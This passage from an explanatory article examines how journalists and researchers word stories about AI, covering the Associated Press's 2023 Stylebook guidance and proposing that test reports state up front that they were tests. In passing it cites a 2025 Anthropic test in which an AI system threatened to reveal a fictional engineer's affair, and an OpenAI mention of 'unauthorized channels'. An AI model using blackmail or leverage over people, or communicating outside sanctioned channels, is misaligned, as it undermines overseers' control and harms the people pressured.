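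Dull wording can also cause a finding to be overlooked. Shardlow and colleagues, who worry about describing AI in human terms, acknowledge that overly technical language makes research harder to read and reduces its impact. OpenAI's phrase "unauthorized channels," for example, is accurate but vague. "Blackmail" was the most alarming word in Anthropic's 2025 report, but it was also the shortest correct name for a threat to reveal an affair. Without that word, members of Congress might never have asked about the test.

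In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, Bender and Inie concede that technical descriptions are "not meaningful to the average user", but argue that journalists and researchers still have a duty to find clear ones.

### Newsroom guidance

In August 2023, the Associated Press added a chapter on AI to its *Stylebook*, the manual many American newsrooms follow. The chapter advises journalists not to give AI systems human characteristics, because they have no thoughts or feelings even if their replies suggest otherwise. It also tells journalists not to use "he" or "she" for AI tools, and not to quote companies' claims about the power of their products without checking them.

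Nobody appears to have compared coverage before and after this advice, so there is no good evidence that reporters follow it. The articles Shardlow and colleagues studied all predate it. Those Nguyen and Wischnewski studied run from 2022 to 2024 and contain no emotional terms, which is consistent with the advice, but reporters may have avoided such terms anyway. The Associated Press's own headlines about the fake Biden call and the watchdog's terrorism tests presented people as the actors. Other outlets, such as CBS in its 2025 report on Claude's "panic", have been less consistent.

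The rule on human characteristics would also have left some of the worst headlines nearly unchanged. "AI system threatens to reveal engineer's affair" attributes no feelings to the system but omits that the engineer was fictional. A more useful rule would require reporters to state in the first sentence of any story about an AI test that it was a test, how often the behaviour occurred and what other options the system had. The existing rule about checking companies' claims might also have improved the stories about DeepSeek's training cost.
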